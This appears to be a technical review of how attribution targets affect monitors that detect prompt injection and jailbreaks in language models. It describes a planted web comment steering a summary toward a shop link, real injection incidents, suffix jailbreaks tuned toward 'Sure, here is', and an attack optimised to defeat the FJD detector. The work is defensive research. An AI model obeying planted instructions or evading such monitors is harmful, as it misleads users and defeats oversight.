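# Which output an attribution should explain when monitoring generative models for manipulation

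## What an attribution explains and how monitors use it

Feature attribution techniques identify which parts of a model's input influenced what the model did. The usual definition, given in *Using Captum to Explain Generative Language Models* (Miglani, Yang and colleagues, 2023), starts with a function $f$ that turns an input with $d$ features into a single number, called the *target*. Each feature then gets a score for its contribution to that number. The features can be words, whole sentences or patches of an image. Every attribution has a target, even if the person running it didn't write it down.

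Researchers developed most of these techniques for classifiers, which sort an input into one of a fixed set of classes. Security researchers now apply them to language models that read untrusted material, hoping to catch text planted to steer the model.

Suppose a user asks an assistant to summarise a web page about mending bicycle punctures. A comment at the foot of the page contains an instruction for any AI that reads it to finish by recommending a certain tyre shop. The assistant replies "The article explains how to find and patch a hole in an inner tube", continues the summary for another sentence or two, and then adds an advertised link to the shop. Only the link comes from the comment, and the user would have got most of the reply, including its first word, anyway.

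A monitor, a program that watches the assistant for manipulation, should be able to connect the link with the comment. The natural way to do this is to attribute the output to the input and see whether the comment scores highly. An attribution explains a single number, so the monitor first has to reduce the reply, which is a few dozen words long, to one.

### How a model produces a reply

Language models read and write *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. To choose the next one, the model turns everything it has read so far into a vector, its last hidden state, and from that vector it computes a raw score for each candidate token, as Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, set out. The raw score is a *logit*. A function known as *softmax* converts the logits into probabilities; for a token $c$ with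 logit $S_c$,

$$P_c = \frac{\exp S_c}{\sum_k \exp S_k}.$$

If the vocabulary held only three tokens, with logits 3, 1 and 0, their probabilities would be about 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. The first token's probability can rise because its own logit rises or because the other logits fall. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) encountered this problem in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* when they generated pictures to represent the classes of an image classifier. An optimiser can raise a class's probability by suppressing the rival classes, so they maximised the logit instead and got clearer pictures. "The score of one token" can therefore mean its logit or its probability, and the two can behave differently.

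Once the model has picked a token, it adds the token to its input and runs the computation again for the next one. This is *autoregressive* generation, and the tokens produced so far are the *generated prefix*. Write $x$ for the input, $y_1, \ldots, y_T$ for the reply and $y_{<t}$ for the prefix before token $t$. The probability of the whole reply is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given everything before it, and logarithms turn the product into a sum:

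$$\log p(y \mid x) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}).$$

A three-token reply with token probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2 has a probability of 0.09 and a log-probability of −0.11 − 0.69 − 1.61 = −2.41. The least likely token contributes the term that is largest in magnitude.

A classifier makes one prediction per input, so the output to explain is fairly clear. It is the score of the chosen class, and the attribution gives one number per input feature. A generative model makes a new prediction at every step. Sarti, Feldhus and colleagues (2023), in *Inseq*, a software library for attributing generated text, describe the result as a matrix with a score for every input token's effect on every output token. Someone has to choose which output tokens to explain and how to combine their scores, and Miglani and colleagues note that there are "numerous choices". Captum, the library they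 work on, uses the summed log-probability of a target string when the user supplies one, and also accepts any custom function of the output.

The generated prefix complicates attribution further because it is both output and input. *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (Nguyen, 2026) gives the example of a model translating "The dog is black" as "Le chien est noir". When the model predicts "noir", the preceding French words are real inputs and good clues, so a method that lets them receive scores will score them highly. Someone who wants to know which English word produced "noir" has to hold the French words fixed and distribute the scores over the prompt alone, which puts "black" on top. The same problem arises with the shop's link. Once the model has generated half of the address, that half may well predict the rest better than anything on the page does, and a careless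 monitor would conclude that the link's own text explains it.

### Four ways to compute the scores

The method that needs the least computation is the *input gradient*, which Simonyan and colleagues introduced for images as a "saliency map". A gradient measures how fast the target changes as each input value changes slightly. Close to the actual input, the target is roughly linear, $S_c(I) \approx w^{T} I + b$, where $w$ is the gradient, and the size of each element of $w$ is the importance score of the matching pixel. A single backward pass through the network computes all the scores. Words can't be changed slightly, so for text the method differentiates with respect to the *embedding*, the vector that the model looks up for each token, and then reduces each token's gradient to one score, often by taking the gradient's length.

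Gradients can miss an input that plainly matters. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give a function of one variable that climbs from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and stays flat after that. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, even though $x$ is the only reason the function has reached 1. Their remedy, *Integrated Gradients*, adds up the gradients along a straight path from a neutral baseline $x'$ to the real input:

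$$A_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f(x' + \alpha(x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha.$$

For an image, the baseline might be a black picture, and for text, a set of all-zero embeddings. In the toy case, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second, so the integral is 0.5 and the score is 2 × 0.5 = 1, which equals the change in the function. In general, the scores add up to the difference between the target at the input and the target at the baseline, a property that Sundararajan and colleagues call completeness. Computing the integral takes 20 to 300 calls to the network, while the plain gradient takes one. Language models have a similar flat region, because the gradient of a token's log-probability with respect to the logits shrinks towards zero as the model approaches certainty about that token. A very effective attack can produce this near-certainty.

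*Leave-one-out* removal needs no calculus. It removes one part of the input, computes the target again, and uses the drop as the score. Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016), in *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, did this with words in film reviews, measuring the relative change in the log-likelihood of the correct sentiment label. Some scores were negative because removing a word made the correct label more likely, as with "enjoying" in a negative review that said "i should be enjoying this". The method needs one extra run of the model for each part removed, and it can miss parts that are redundant. If the puncture page carried the same planted comment twice, removing either copy would change almost nothing, so both would score near zero. *AttnTrace* (Wang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) describes this weakness and the opposite one, where several passages produce the output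 only in combination. Shapley values, which average a part's effect over every possible subset of the other parts, deal with both, but the number of subsets doubles with each part added.

*Attention weights* are available without extra computation because the model produces them in ordinary operation. In a transformer, the architecture behind current language models, each position gathers information from earlier positions through a weighted average. The weights are $\lambda_i = \mathrm{softmax}(q \cdot k_i / \sqrt{d})$, where the query vector $q$ belongs to the current position, the key vector $k_i$ belongs to position $i$, and $d$ is the length of the vectors. A large model has hundreds of "heads" that each do this separately, and the simplest attribution averages the weights over all of them. Researchers have long disputed whether this average explains anything. *Attention is not Explanation*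 (Jain and Wallace, 2019) found that the weights often failed to correlate with gradient scores, and that very different weights could produce the same prediction. *Attention is not not Explanation* (Wiegreffe and Pinter, 2019) replied that the answer depends on what one means by explanation, and that the alternative weights did badly on a simple diagnostic. Both papers predate the current models. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) argues that plain averages are unreliable but that some heads are more useful than others, so its method learns how far to trust each head by checking it against actual removals. Unlike the other three methods, attention has no explicit target, but the analyst in effect chooses one by deciding which tokens of the reply to average over.

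### Faithfulness and the deletion test

Attribution scores that look right are easy to produce. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish *plausibility*, how convincing an explanation is to people, from *faithfulness*, how accurately it reflects the way the model reached its decision. They argue that tests of faithfulness should not involve human judgement, because a person who could tell whether an explanation matched the model's workings would not need the explanation. They also argue that faithfulness is a matter of degree, because every explanation simplifies and someone can always find a counterexample.

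Their warning applies to monitors. A heat map that highlights the comment on the puncture page will look convincing because the comment is obviously suspicious, but the model might have ignored it. In that case, a faithful attribution would give the comment a low score, and a benchmark that measures how often the top scores fall on planted text would record a miss.

The standard check is the *deletion test*. Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, proposed the image version, which disturbs regions of a picture to test a heat map's ranking of them. If the ranking is good, disturbing the top regions should make the model's score fall quickly. Cohen-Wang and colleagues use a text version, the top-$k$ drop:

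$$\log p(Y \mid X) - \log p(Y \mid X \text{ without its } k \text{ highest-scoring parts}).$$

The reply $Y$ is the same in both terms. In *re-scoring*, the tester feeds the original reply back through the model and reads off its new probability. Nguyen points out that letting the model write a new reply answers a different question.

Deletion may produce an input unlike anything the model saw in training, and the score may fall for that reason alone. Sundararajan and colleagues raised this problem in 2017, and it remains unsolved. *ICE* (2026) concludes that measured faithfulness depends on how the tester alters the input, for example by deleting words or replacing them with other text. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) addresses the problem in its definition, which calls an attribution faithful only if its scores predict the effects of a stated family of alterations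 and training prepared the model for inputs altered in that way. The problem is probably less serious for monitors of web pages, since a page with one comment removed is still an ordinary web page, whereas an image with some of its embeddings set to zero is a more unusual input.

The choice of target matters as much for testing an attribution as for computing it. Someone could compute scores for the first word of the puncture summary and test them by deleting parts of the input and measuring the change in that word's probability. The scores could do very well on this test even if they ranked the planted comment last, because the test doesn't measure whether the link appears. A monitor needs scores that are faithful to the behaviour at issue, so that removing the high-scoring parts makes the link go away.

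### Prompt injection and what the monitor has to do

The comment on the puncture page is a *prompt injection*, material planted in something the model reads to divert it from the user's request. *Not what you've signed up for* (2023) introduced the indirect form and demonstrated it on systems including Bing Chat. In this form, the attacker leaves text where the assistant will find it, without ever talking to the assistant. *PromptLocate* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a case very similar to the running example, in which a comment on a content-sharing page causes an AI search summary to send users to the attacker's site.

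Such attacks are in use. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security company Zscaler found websites with hidden text designed to push AI agents into making cryptocurrency payments. *Claude Code can be hijacked by a web page* (Constantin, 2026) describes a researcher who asked Anthropic's coding assistant to summarise a page and got it to run attacker code up to 80% of the time. Anthropic said the assistant was working as designed. *AttnTrace* (Wang et al.) cites a Nikkei investigation that found researchers from 14 universities had hidden instructions to give positive reviews in their papers, using white or tiny type.

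Images can also carry an injection. *Localize and Neutralize* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) studies pictures altered so slightly that they look almost unchanged to a person. The attacker chooses a reply and searches, within a limit on how far the pixels may move, for the picture that makes that reply most probable. Zhang and colleagues blanked out the embeddings of one such picture, aimed at the vision-language model Qwen2-VL, one short stretch at a time. Blanking most stretches made no significant difference to the attack, but blanking a few narrow ones cut its success sharply. This is encouraging for locating attacks because it suggests that there is a small region to find.

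Studies of monitoring usually assume a strong attacker. In Jia and colleagues' version, the attacker knows the model's internals, the user's instruction, the rest of the page and the locating method, but controls only part of the data. If the attacker had written the whole page, there would be nothing to locate. The defender does not know how many prompts the attacker planted or what kind of attack it was, and cannot see inside the assistant's model, so its gradients and attention weights are unavailable. Wang and colleagues suggest running an open model such as Llama-3.1-8B over the same text as a stand-in. The scores then explain the stand-in's probability for the reply, which may not resemble the assistant's.

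Monitors use attribution for three jobs. One is detecting an attack, a yes-or-no decision that should ideally be made before the user sees the reply. A high attribution score is not enough to show an attack, because the article's paragraphs about inner tubes also influenced the summary, as they should have. *AgentWatcher* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses attribution only to narrow the search. The system picks out a few short windows of influential text and passes them to a second language model, which applies written rules to decide whether they contain an injected instruction. In one of the paper's examples, an attacker gets an assistant to email the right person but include a phishing advertisement in the body. A defence that only checks where data flows would miss this attack, and presumably the tyre shop's link too.

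*Locating* the source means returning the planted text, so that someone can remove it and redo the summary, or find out who posted it. Jia and colleagues tried general attribution methods for this and found them less accurate than a purpose-built one. They had difficulty choosing a cut-off score to separate injected passages from clean ones. The scores were also less informative when an injection had derailed the user's task without the injected task being completed.

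*Explaining* an attack afterwards is forensic work. *PIShield* (2025) treats this as the general purpose of attribution-based defences, which are used after something else has detected the attack. Speed matters less for this work. *AttnTrace* takes around 10 seconds per case and the earlier method TracLLM takes more than 100, delays that are acceptable to an investigator but probably not to a user waiting for a summary.

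Someone investigating a complaint about the tyre shop can ask where the link came from, so the target is more or less given. If a monitor runs before anyone has complained, its designers have to choose the target in advance, without knowing which part of the reply the attacker cares about.

### Five candidate targets

The choice is a real one, since Nguyen found that changing what an attribution explains can substantially reorder its scores. For the puncture page, the candidates are:

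- The **first-token target** is the logit or log-probability of the first token the model generates, here "The".
- The **sequence target** is the log-probability of the whole reply, from "The" to the end of the link, summed over its tokens.
- The **hidden-state norm target** is the length of the model's last internal vector at the position that predicts "The", whatever token the model goes on to choose.
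- The **contrastive target** is the difference in score between what the model wrote and a stated alternative, the *foil*, such as the same summary with an ordinary closing sentence in place of the link.
- The **action target** applies when the assistant is about to do something, such as open the shop's page, and is either the log-probability of that tool call or whether the assistant still proposes it when it runs again without part of the input.

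## How much the result changes with the target

If all five candidate targets gave the same ranking of an input's parts, a monitor's designers could pick whichever took the least computation. Checking this requires a comparison that changes only the target and keeps the model, input, reply and attribution method the same. The most direct evidence of this kind comes from Nguyen's 2026 paper, the source of the French translation example.

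### The Attribution Contract

Nguyen argues that an attribution score has no fixed meaning until someone states the question it answers. The paper's name for that statement is an *Attribution Contract*, and it has five parts, whose initials spell SCOPE:

- the score, meaning the quantity to explain, such as a logit, a probability or a log-probability;
- the conditioning, meaning whatever stays fixed (a fixed token remains in the model's input at its real value, but the method does not vary it and gives it no score);
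- the output, which could be one token, a passage or the whole reply;
- the process by which the model generates text, such as left to right;
- the eligible features, meaning the parts of the input that can receive a score.

The score and the output together determine the target. The other parts affect how the method shares out credit for it.

The French example covers three contracts. Two explain "noir", one with the French prefix eligible for scores and the other with it held fixed. The third explains the whole French sentence and scores only the English prompt. For the puncture page, the matching questions would be what predicted the second half of the shop's address, what on the page predicted that half given the first, and what on the page accounts for the whole reply.

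Changing only the output can reorder the scores. Miglani and colleagues gave a model a prompt about the interests of Dave, a lawyer in Palm Coast, Florida, and used Shapley values to score five of its details against the continuation "playing golf, hiking, and cooking". For golf, the city had the highest score, 1.08, and the occupation came second with 0.76. The city scored −0.88 for hiking and −0.27 for cooking. The Shapley value for a sum of targets is the sum of the separate values, so for the three hobbies together the city scores about −0.07 and the occupation 0.59. Judging by the total alone, a reader would conclude that Palm Coast hardly mattered, although it was the strongest influence on golf.

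Nguyen also uses the contract to sort published methods that appear to compete. Some explain a whole reply and others a single token, and the three variants of one gradient method, Jacobian Scopes, differ only in the score. Ranking such methods by accuracy can therefore mean comparing explanations of different things.

### Three scores for the same token

For the main experiments, Nguyen used OLMoE-1B-7B, a small open language model, and the first 120 questions from the validation set of Natural Questions Open, a collection of factual questions. The model wrote answers of up to 16 tokens, always choosing the most probable next token. For each generated token, Nguyen then used Integrated Gradients, starting from all-zero embeddings, to score the input tokens three times, once each with the generated token's logit, log-probability and probability as the target.

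Two measures compare the resulting rankings. Spearman's rank correlation is 1 when two rankings are identical and around 0 when they are unrelated. The top-5 overlap is the share of the five highest-scoring prompt tokens that two rankings have in common.

| Targets compared | Rank correlation | Top-5 overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Logit and log-probability | 0.57 | 0.60 |
| Logit and probability | 0.62 | 0.54 |
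| Log-probability and probability | 0.47 | 0.43 |

These differences are large, given that all three numbers describe the same token at the same moment. The overlap is probably the better guide for a monitor, because a rank correlation gives as much weight to a swap between two negligible tokens as to a swap at the top. An overlap of 0.43 means only about two of the top five tokens are the same on average. A system like *AgentWatcher*, which passes a few high-scoring windows of text to a second model, could pass different windows depending on the target. But each window pools the scores of many tokens, so the order of the windows may change less.

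Differentiating the three scores shows where the disagreement comes from. Write $S_k$ for the logit of token $k$, $p_k$ for its probability and $c$ for the token the model chose. Then

$$\nabla \log p_c = \nabla S_c - \sum_k p_k \nabla S_k, \qquad \nabla p_c = p_c\, \nabla \log p_c.$$

The gradient of the log-probability is the gradient of the chosen token's logit minus the probability-weighted average of the gradients of all the logits. Suppose the model chose the first token in the three-token vocabulary from earlier, with logits 3, 1 and 0. Word A raises all three logits at a rate of 2, and word B raises only the chosen token's logit, at a rate of 1. With the logit as target, A scores 2 and B scores 1. With the log-probability, A scores 2 − 2 = 0 and B scores 1 − 0.84 = 0.16, so the order reverses. *Not Just a Black Box* (2016) pointed out that an input contributing equally to every logit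 has no effect after the softmax.

The probability's gradient is the log-probability's gradient multiplied by $p_c$, which is the same positive number for every input, so the two targets rank the inputs identically at any single point. They differ in Nguyen's results because Integrated Gradients adds up gradients along a path, and $p_c$ changes along the way. Suppose word A alone raises the probability from 0.001 to 0.1 over the first half of the path, and word B alone raises it from 0.1 to 0.9 over the second half. The log-probability rises by 4.6 in the first half and 2.2 in the second, so A gets the larger attribution. The probability rises by about 0.1 and then 0.8, so under a probability target B gets the larger attribution, and A gets little for making an almost impossible token merely unlikely.

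Leave-one-out ranks the parts of the input in the same order whether the target is a token's probability or its logarithm, because the lower the probability after a part is removed, the bigger the drop on both scales. The same is true for the probability of a whole reply and its logarithm. For a monitor that removes one passage at a time, the choice between them therefore only affects where to set the alarm threshold. The raw logit can still give a different order.

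A logit's absolute size is arbitrary, because adding the same constant to every logit leaves the model's predictions unchanged. *Every Component Is a Lookup* (2026) reports that GPT-2's raw logits sit around −100. If a method's scores must add up to the target, they will then have to account for that offset, so the paper first subtracts the average logit over the vocabulary. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) explains logits anyway, partly because the gradient through the softmax vanishes when the model is very confident.

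The log-odds of the token, $\log \frac{p_c}{1-p_c}$, avoid both difficulties. The constant cancels, and since $\nabla \log p_c = (1 - p_c)\,\nabla \log \frac{p_c}{1-p_c}$, the log-odds gradient lacks the factor $1 - p_c$, which shrinks as confidence grows. This factor doesn't affect the ranking for one token at one point, but it does when a target sums over many tokens. The log-probability scales the log-odds gradient by 0.01 for a token with probability 0.99, and by 0.5 for a token with probability 0.5. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) found that log-odds helped in tracing a model's behaviour to its training documents. Log-odds gradients brought out a small set of important tokens that the usual log-probability gradients had suppressed. This result does not show whether log-odds also help to trace a reply to a prompt.

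### The self-attribution fallacy

When the generated prefix (the model's own earlier tokens) is eligible for attribution, it receives a large share. In Nguyen's experiment, it received 29% of the total attribution by absolute size, compared with 25% for the question and 10% for the system prompt. The remaining 36% went to the chat template's formatting tokens, largely to the marker that opens the text, which tends to receive attribution despite carrying no content.

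Nguyen uses the term *self-attribution fallacy* for misreading such a result by treating scores on generated tokens as evidence about the prompt. In the paper's example, someone is debugging a summary that contains an invented fact. The attribution map puts most of the weight on the preceding words of the summary and little on the source document, so the person decides that the document had nothing to do with the error. The map can't support this conclusion because it shows what helped to predict the next token, and the preceding words would be good predictors even if a passage in the document had first led the model toward the error. The mistake also leads to the wrong repair, since the person would adjust how the model generates text and leave the passage alone.

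The order of the prompt tokens also depends on whether the prefix is held fixed, so hiding the prefix scores from the final map doesn't solve the problem. Nguyen reran the attribution with the prefix fixed by giving the generated tokens their real embeddings at every point on the path, which forces their scores to zero. The new ranking of prompt tokens had a correlation of 0.63 with the old one and a top-5 overlap of 0.56.

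Fixing the prefix has a cost of its own. If the planted comment produced the first half of the shop's address and the first half produced the second, an attribution for the second half with the prefix fixed may give the comment nothing. Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, propose sending this indirect influence back to the prompt. Their method, CAGE, scores every earlier token's influence on each new one, sets negative scores to zero, and rescales the rest so that each generated token's incoming scores add up to 1. It then multiplies the scores along every route from the prompt to the token in question and adds up the routes. If $A$ is the table of direct influences, the table of total influences is

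$$Y = A(I - A)^{-1}.$$

Suppose an attribution assigns 80% of the first half of the address to the comment and 20% to the rest of the page. It assigns 90% of the second half to the first half and 10% directly to the rest of the page. The comment's direct score for the second half is zero, but its total score, which includes its influence through the first half, is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72.

Walker and Ewetz added this step to five existing attribution methods and compared each with its plain version, using Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models of 3 to 8 billion parameters. They deleted prompt sentences in order of score and measured how quickly the probability of the original output fell. CAGE did better in all 80 comparisons in the main results, by 11% on average for fact listing and multi-step question answering and by 16% for arithmetic problems. This is good evidence that indirect influence matters when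 a model reasons in steps. The rescaling is a drawback for an alarm because the prompt's scores for any token always total 1, so they can rank passages but can't show that the prompt as a whole had little influence.

### Useful rankings from incomplete scores

On OLMoE, Integrated Gradients often failed at completeness, meaning that the sum of its scores was far from the change in the target. OLMoE is a *mixture of experts*, in which a router at each layer sends each token to a few of many parallel blocks. As the input moves along the integration path, the router switches blocks abruptly, and the gradients miss the resulting jumps in the output. Over 60 questions, Nguyen found a median shortfall of 56% of the change with 20 integration steps, 121% with 50 and 47% with 200. When the model replayed the routing it had used for the real input, the shortfall fell steadily, from 37% at 50 steps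 to 17% at 200. But freezing the routing also changes what the scores explain, because they leave out any effect a planted instruction has by sending tokens to different blocks.

Nguyen then tested whether the rankings were useful even though the sums were wrong. A deletion test removed the top-scoring tokens first, and an insertion test restored them first. Each compared the resulting change with the changes from five random orders. The attribution ranking beat the random ones for 91% of the generated tokens under deletion and for 78% under insertion. The size of the completeness error correlated only weakly with how well the rankings did (−0.26 and −0.22). Completeness is therefore a poor test for someone who only needs to know which tokens to examine. However, beating a random order is a weak standard, and under insertion the rankings did not meet it for more than a fifth of the tokens.

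All these figures come from one attribution method, and the rankings come from one model giving very short answers to factual questions. Some of the disagreement between targets may be numerical error, since the integration was unstable on this model. Longer replies have longer prefixes, which would probably receive more than 29% of the attribution. Summing over a longer reply also raises the separate problem of dilution. The correlations compare different scores of one token, so they don't measure how much a first-token ranking differs from a whole-reply ranking. The experiments show that rankings change with the target, but none included an attacker, so they don't show which target would rank a planted comment first.

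### Models with no first token

A masked diffusion model, the most common kind of diffusion language model in this research, starts with a row of blanks and fills them in over many steps, in no fixed order, so there is no first token to explain. Nguyen lists three alternatives: the state of the text at an intermediate step, the contribution of each step to the final text, and the final text as a whole. Aswal and Hudelot (2026), in *Temporally-Resolved Token Attribution Reveals the Generation Dynamics of Diffusion Language Models*, applied Integrated Gradients to a 355-million-parameter model of this type. Their default target at each step was the summed log-probability of the tokens filled in so far. In a task with yes-or-no answers, 93% of examples had no attribution to the prompt at the first of 64 steps, because the model had not yet filled in anything to explain, and the share didn't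 fall below 1% until step 53. They also had the model fill in a missing sentence in short stories, and tested whether it wrote better sentences when it drew more on the surrounding text. The correlation was 0.013 with the model's own sentence as the target and 0.197 with the original author's sentence as a fixed target. They suspect that the higher figure is misleading, because the author's sentence gets larger gradients whenever the model happens to write something similar. Both targets gave scores with the same general shape, with peaks on either side of the gap. An attacker's influence could enter at any step, and a monitor that looked only at the earliest steps would usually find nothing to attribute.

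### Targets that compare texts

Many commercial models return text without probabilities, which rules out all the targets based on logits. Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models*, deal with this by using *scalarizers*, functions that turn an output into a number. Their system, MExGen, removes parts of the input, lets the model write a new reply, and measures how much the new reply resembles the original. They tried five text-only scalarizers:

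- the similarity of the two texts' embeddings (Sim);
- BERTScore, a standard measure of similarity between texts (BERT);
- the probability that a second language model would produce the original reply after reading the new one (BART);
- the same probability from a summarisation model (SUMM);
- the odds, according to a model trained to judge entailment, that the new reply follows from the original (Log NLI).

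A sixth scalarizer, for models whose token probabilities are available, is the average log-probability per token of the original reply. For a given reply, it ranks inputs exactly as the sequence target does, because the average is the sum divided by the number of tokens in the reply, which is fixed.

The text-only scalarizers largely agreed with one another. Rank correlations between their scores ranged from 0.68 to 0.95 when DistilBART, a small summarisation model, summarised news articles, and from 0.77 to 0.89 when Flan-T5-Large answered questions about short passages. Log-probability agreed with them less, with correlations of 0.43 to 0.58 for the summaries and 0.44 to 0.47 for the answers. These are close to Nguyen's figures, although Monteiro Paes and colleagues used different models and gradient-free methods based on removing text.

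The disagreement in this comparison, however, could come from the similarity measures, from generating a new reply, or from both. The log-probability scalarizer re-scores the original reply, while the others score a new one. If the planted comment were removed from the puncture page, the link's probability in the original reply would fall sharply. A new summary would probably be the old one without its last line, which might barely change a measure of overall similarity.

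Monteiro Paes and colleagues also tested each set of scores against every scalarizer by removing the top-scoring text and measuring the effect. Scores generally did best when tested with the scalarizer that had produced them. This is to be expected if each target measures something different, and it means that a developer can make a method look good by testing it on its own target. Scores based on log-probability did well in all the tests, and the researchers recommend them wherever probabilities are available. BERTScore was the best substitute when probabilities weren't available.

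In a survey of 88 machine-learning practitioners at a large technology company, 64% preferred the explanations based on BERTScore and 31% preferred those based on log-probability. They also thought, by 57% to 35%, that the BERTScore explanations better captured how the model had written its summary. Jacovi and Goldberg's distinction between plausibility and faithfulness applies here, because the participants judged highlighted text by eye and could not check it against the model's behaviour. A security team that chooses a target by looking at sample heat maps could easily pick the less faithful one.

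### Default targets in common software

Many people who run an attribution never choose a target, because the software has a default. In Inseq, the library by Sarti and colleagues, the default target is the probability of the next token, though entropy, perplexity and a contrastive target are among the other options. Captum's default is log-probability, for each generated token and for the whole sequence, according to its *LLM Attribution Classes*. Running Integrated Gradients in both libraries with the default settings would therefore compare the two scores that agreed least in Nguyen's experiment, with a correlation of 0.47.

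The derivatives above show that converting logits to probabilities generally changes the attribution scores, and Nguyen measured a correlation of 0.62 between the logit and probability rankings. Inseq's *Custom Attribution Targets for Contrastive Attribution* incorrectly says, in defense of its default, that the conversion "doesn't affect the attribution scores". The conversion does preserve a gradient ranking in special cases, for example when the input affects only the chosen token's logit.

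How the prefix is treated also depends on the library. For models that read the prompt and the reply as one continuous text, as most current assistants do, Inseq scores everything before the current token, including what the model has already written. The self-attribution fallacy arises in this setting. Captum's text-removal methods instead score parts of the prompt.

Captum also has the model generate a reply if the user supplies none, and by default it stops after 25 tokens. That would cut off the summary of the puncture page during its discussion of inner tubes, so the attribution would not cover the link. Supplying the assistant's full reply avoids the problem.

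## The case for the first generated token

The score of the first token the model generates is the simplest target to compute. It takes one forward and one backward pass, which the monitor can finish before the user sees a word. Zhang and colleagues, who study adversarial images, consider the first token because gradients through a whole reply take more time and computation.

The main advantage of explaining the first generated token is that the monitor doesn't have to wait for the full reply. A model generates a 300-token reply in 300 steps, and a monitor that needs the finished reply must either hold it back from the user or let unchecked text through. The saving in computation is more limited. Re-scoring a finished reply feeds all of its tokens through the model together, so a gradient for the whole reply also takes one forward and one backward pass, though over a longer text.

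In *LLM Jailbreak Detection for (Almost) Free!* (Chen, Xia and colleagues, 2025), Llama 2 took 394 seconds to answer a set of harmless prompts with no monitoring. It took 405 seconds, about 3% more, with *GradSafe* (Xie, Fang and colleagues, 2024), a detector that adds one forward and one backward pass per prompt. It took 1,568 seconds with SmoothLLM, a defence that runs the model on ten altered copies of each prompt.

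### Refusal and compliance

A target that takes little compute to explain is useful only if it carries information about attacks. The opening of the reply carries a lot of information about *jailbreaks*, which are prompts that get a model to fulfil a request it would normally refuse. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) gave two chat models 330 harmful instructions. Llama-2-7B-Chat began its reply with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time, and Gemma-7B-1.1-IT began with "I am unable" 96.7% of the time.

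Qi and colleagues then forced the base versions of these models, which had no safety training, to begin their replies with a refusal. The Llama base model normally gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the instructions, but this fell to 2.1% when its reply had to start with "I apologize, but I cannot". For the Gemma base model, the figure fell from 85.4% to 1.0%. Pretraining alone had evidently taught both models to continue a refusal once it had begun.

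Conversely, when Qi and colleagues forced the safety-trained models to begin with the opening tokens of a harmful answer, the share of harmful replies rose from near zero to over 50% as the forced opening got longer. They also found that, on a set of harmful answers, the predictions of the trained and base models differed sharply over the first few tokens and much less after that. They call this *shallow safety alignment* and suggest two causes. First, people who write training examples rarely start to answer a harmful request and then refuse. Second, a model that has learned to open with a refusal almost never produces a harmful opening during reinforcement learning, so it gets no penalty for what it would have written next.

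Many jailbreaks exploit this weakness directly. One common type appends a string of characters to the harmful request and adjusts it until the model is likely to begin with "Sure, here is". The attacker therefore optimises almost exactly the number that a first-token attribution explains, which makes the attribution very well suited to monitoring for this attack.

However, the evidence supports explaining the first few tokens better than it supports explaining only the first. "I cannot", "I apologize" and "I can help with that" all start with the same word. For a model like Llama 2, the first token may be "I" whether it refuses or complies, and only the next token distinguishes the two.

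### Detectors that use the first token

Chen and colleagues built FJD, a detector that uses the model's confidence in its first token, measured as the probability of the most likely candidate. They observed that this confidence was often lower for jailbreaks than for harmless prompts. One of their explanations is that a jailbroken model still has some tendency to refuse, so it splits its probability between two ways of starting.

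FJD widens the gap in two ways. It puts a short instruction such as "You are a good Assistant" before the prompt, which tends to raise confidence more for harmless prompts than for jailbreaks. It also divides the logits by a constant, the *temperature*, before the softmax. This can change which of two prompts gets the higher confidence. In the paper's example, one prompt gives logits of 10, 9 and 1 and another gives 10, 8 and 8. Their top probabilities are 0.73 and 0.79 before scaling, and 0.62 and 0.58 at a temperature of 2. FJD needs no extra pass through the model, and the total time was 396 seconds.

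The usual measure for such detectors is the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen attack looks more suspicious than a randomly chosen harmless prompt. A perfect detector has an AUC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. The table shows some of the results for AutoDAN, which evolves readable jailbreak prompts with a genetic algorithm, and AdvPrompter, which uses a second language model to write them. Both columns include temperature scaling.

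| Model and attack | First-token confidence | With the added instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, AutoDAN | 0.89 | 0.96 |
| Vicuna 7B, AutoDAN | 0.17 | 0.80 |
| Vicuna 7B, AdvPrompter | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| Vicuna 13B, AutoDAN | 0.05 | 0.94 |
| Vicuna 13B, AdvPrompter | 0.90 | 0.72 |

An AUC of 0.05 means that the signal is strong but reversed, because AutoDAN made Vicuna 13B more confident than harmless prompts did. Reversing the rule would catch AutoDAN but miss AdvPrompter. The added instruction mostly fixes this, but an attacker who knows about the detector can undo the fix. When Chen and colleagues optimised an attack on Vicuna 7B against FJD itself, the AUC fell to 0.48. Attacks that they optimised on other models and transferred to Vicuna were much easier to detect, with AUCs of about 0.9.

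Confidence is a single number for the whole prompt, so it can't show which parts of the prompt affected it. But Chen and colleagues also ran an attribution, using the gradient method in Inseq, to see how much of the total score went to their added instruction. On Vicuna 7B, the instruction's share was larger for harmless prompts than for jailbreaks, and the difference was clearer with the first token as the target than with an average over the first five or ten. This is direct evidence that a first-token attribution can hold information that a longer target dilutes, but it is narrow, since it comes from one model and concerns the score of one harmless sentence that the defenders wrote. Averaging confidence over up to ten tokens improved detection for some models and attacks but made it much worse for AutoDAN.

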